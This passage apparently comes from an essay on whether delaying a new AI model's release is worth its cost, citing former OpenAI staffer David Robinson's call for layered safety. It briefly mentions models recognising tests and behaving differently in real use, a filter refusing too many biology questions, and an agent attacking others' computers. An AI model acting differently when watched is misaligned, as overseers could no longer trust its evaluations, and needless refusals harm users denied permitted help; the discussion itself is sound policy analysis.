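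Suppose a new model would bring £1 billion of benefits a month, so that a six-week delay would cost about £1.4 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by more than 0.14 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so people will favour or oppose the delay depending on whether they think six weeks of work could achieve it.

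Developers who wait also learn less from use. San Francisco's blackout exposed a backlog that smaller power cuts had not, and users find faults that testers missed. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the drafting of its safety framework, thinks this kind of trial and error has become too dangerous. World Journal's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* reports his view that AI companies should instead plan carefully and build several layers of protection, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that inevitable human mistakes don't become disasters.

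Trial and error is a good way to find faults that are common and reversible, such as a filter that refuses too many biology questions, but a terrible way to find out whether an agent will attack other people's computers. Robinson also warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in real use. He means this as a reason for caution, but it also weakens the case for simply waiting, because developers may learn very little from another six months of tests that a model can recognise.
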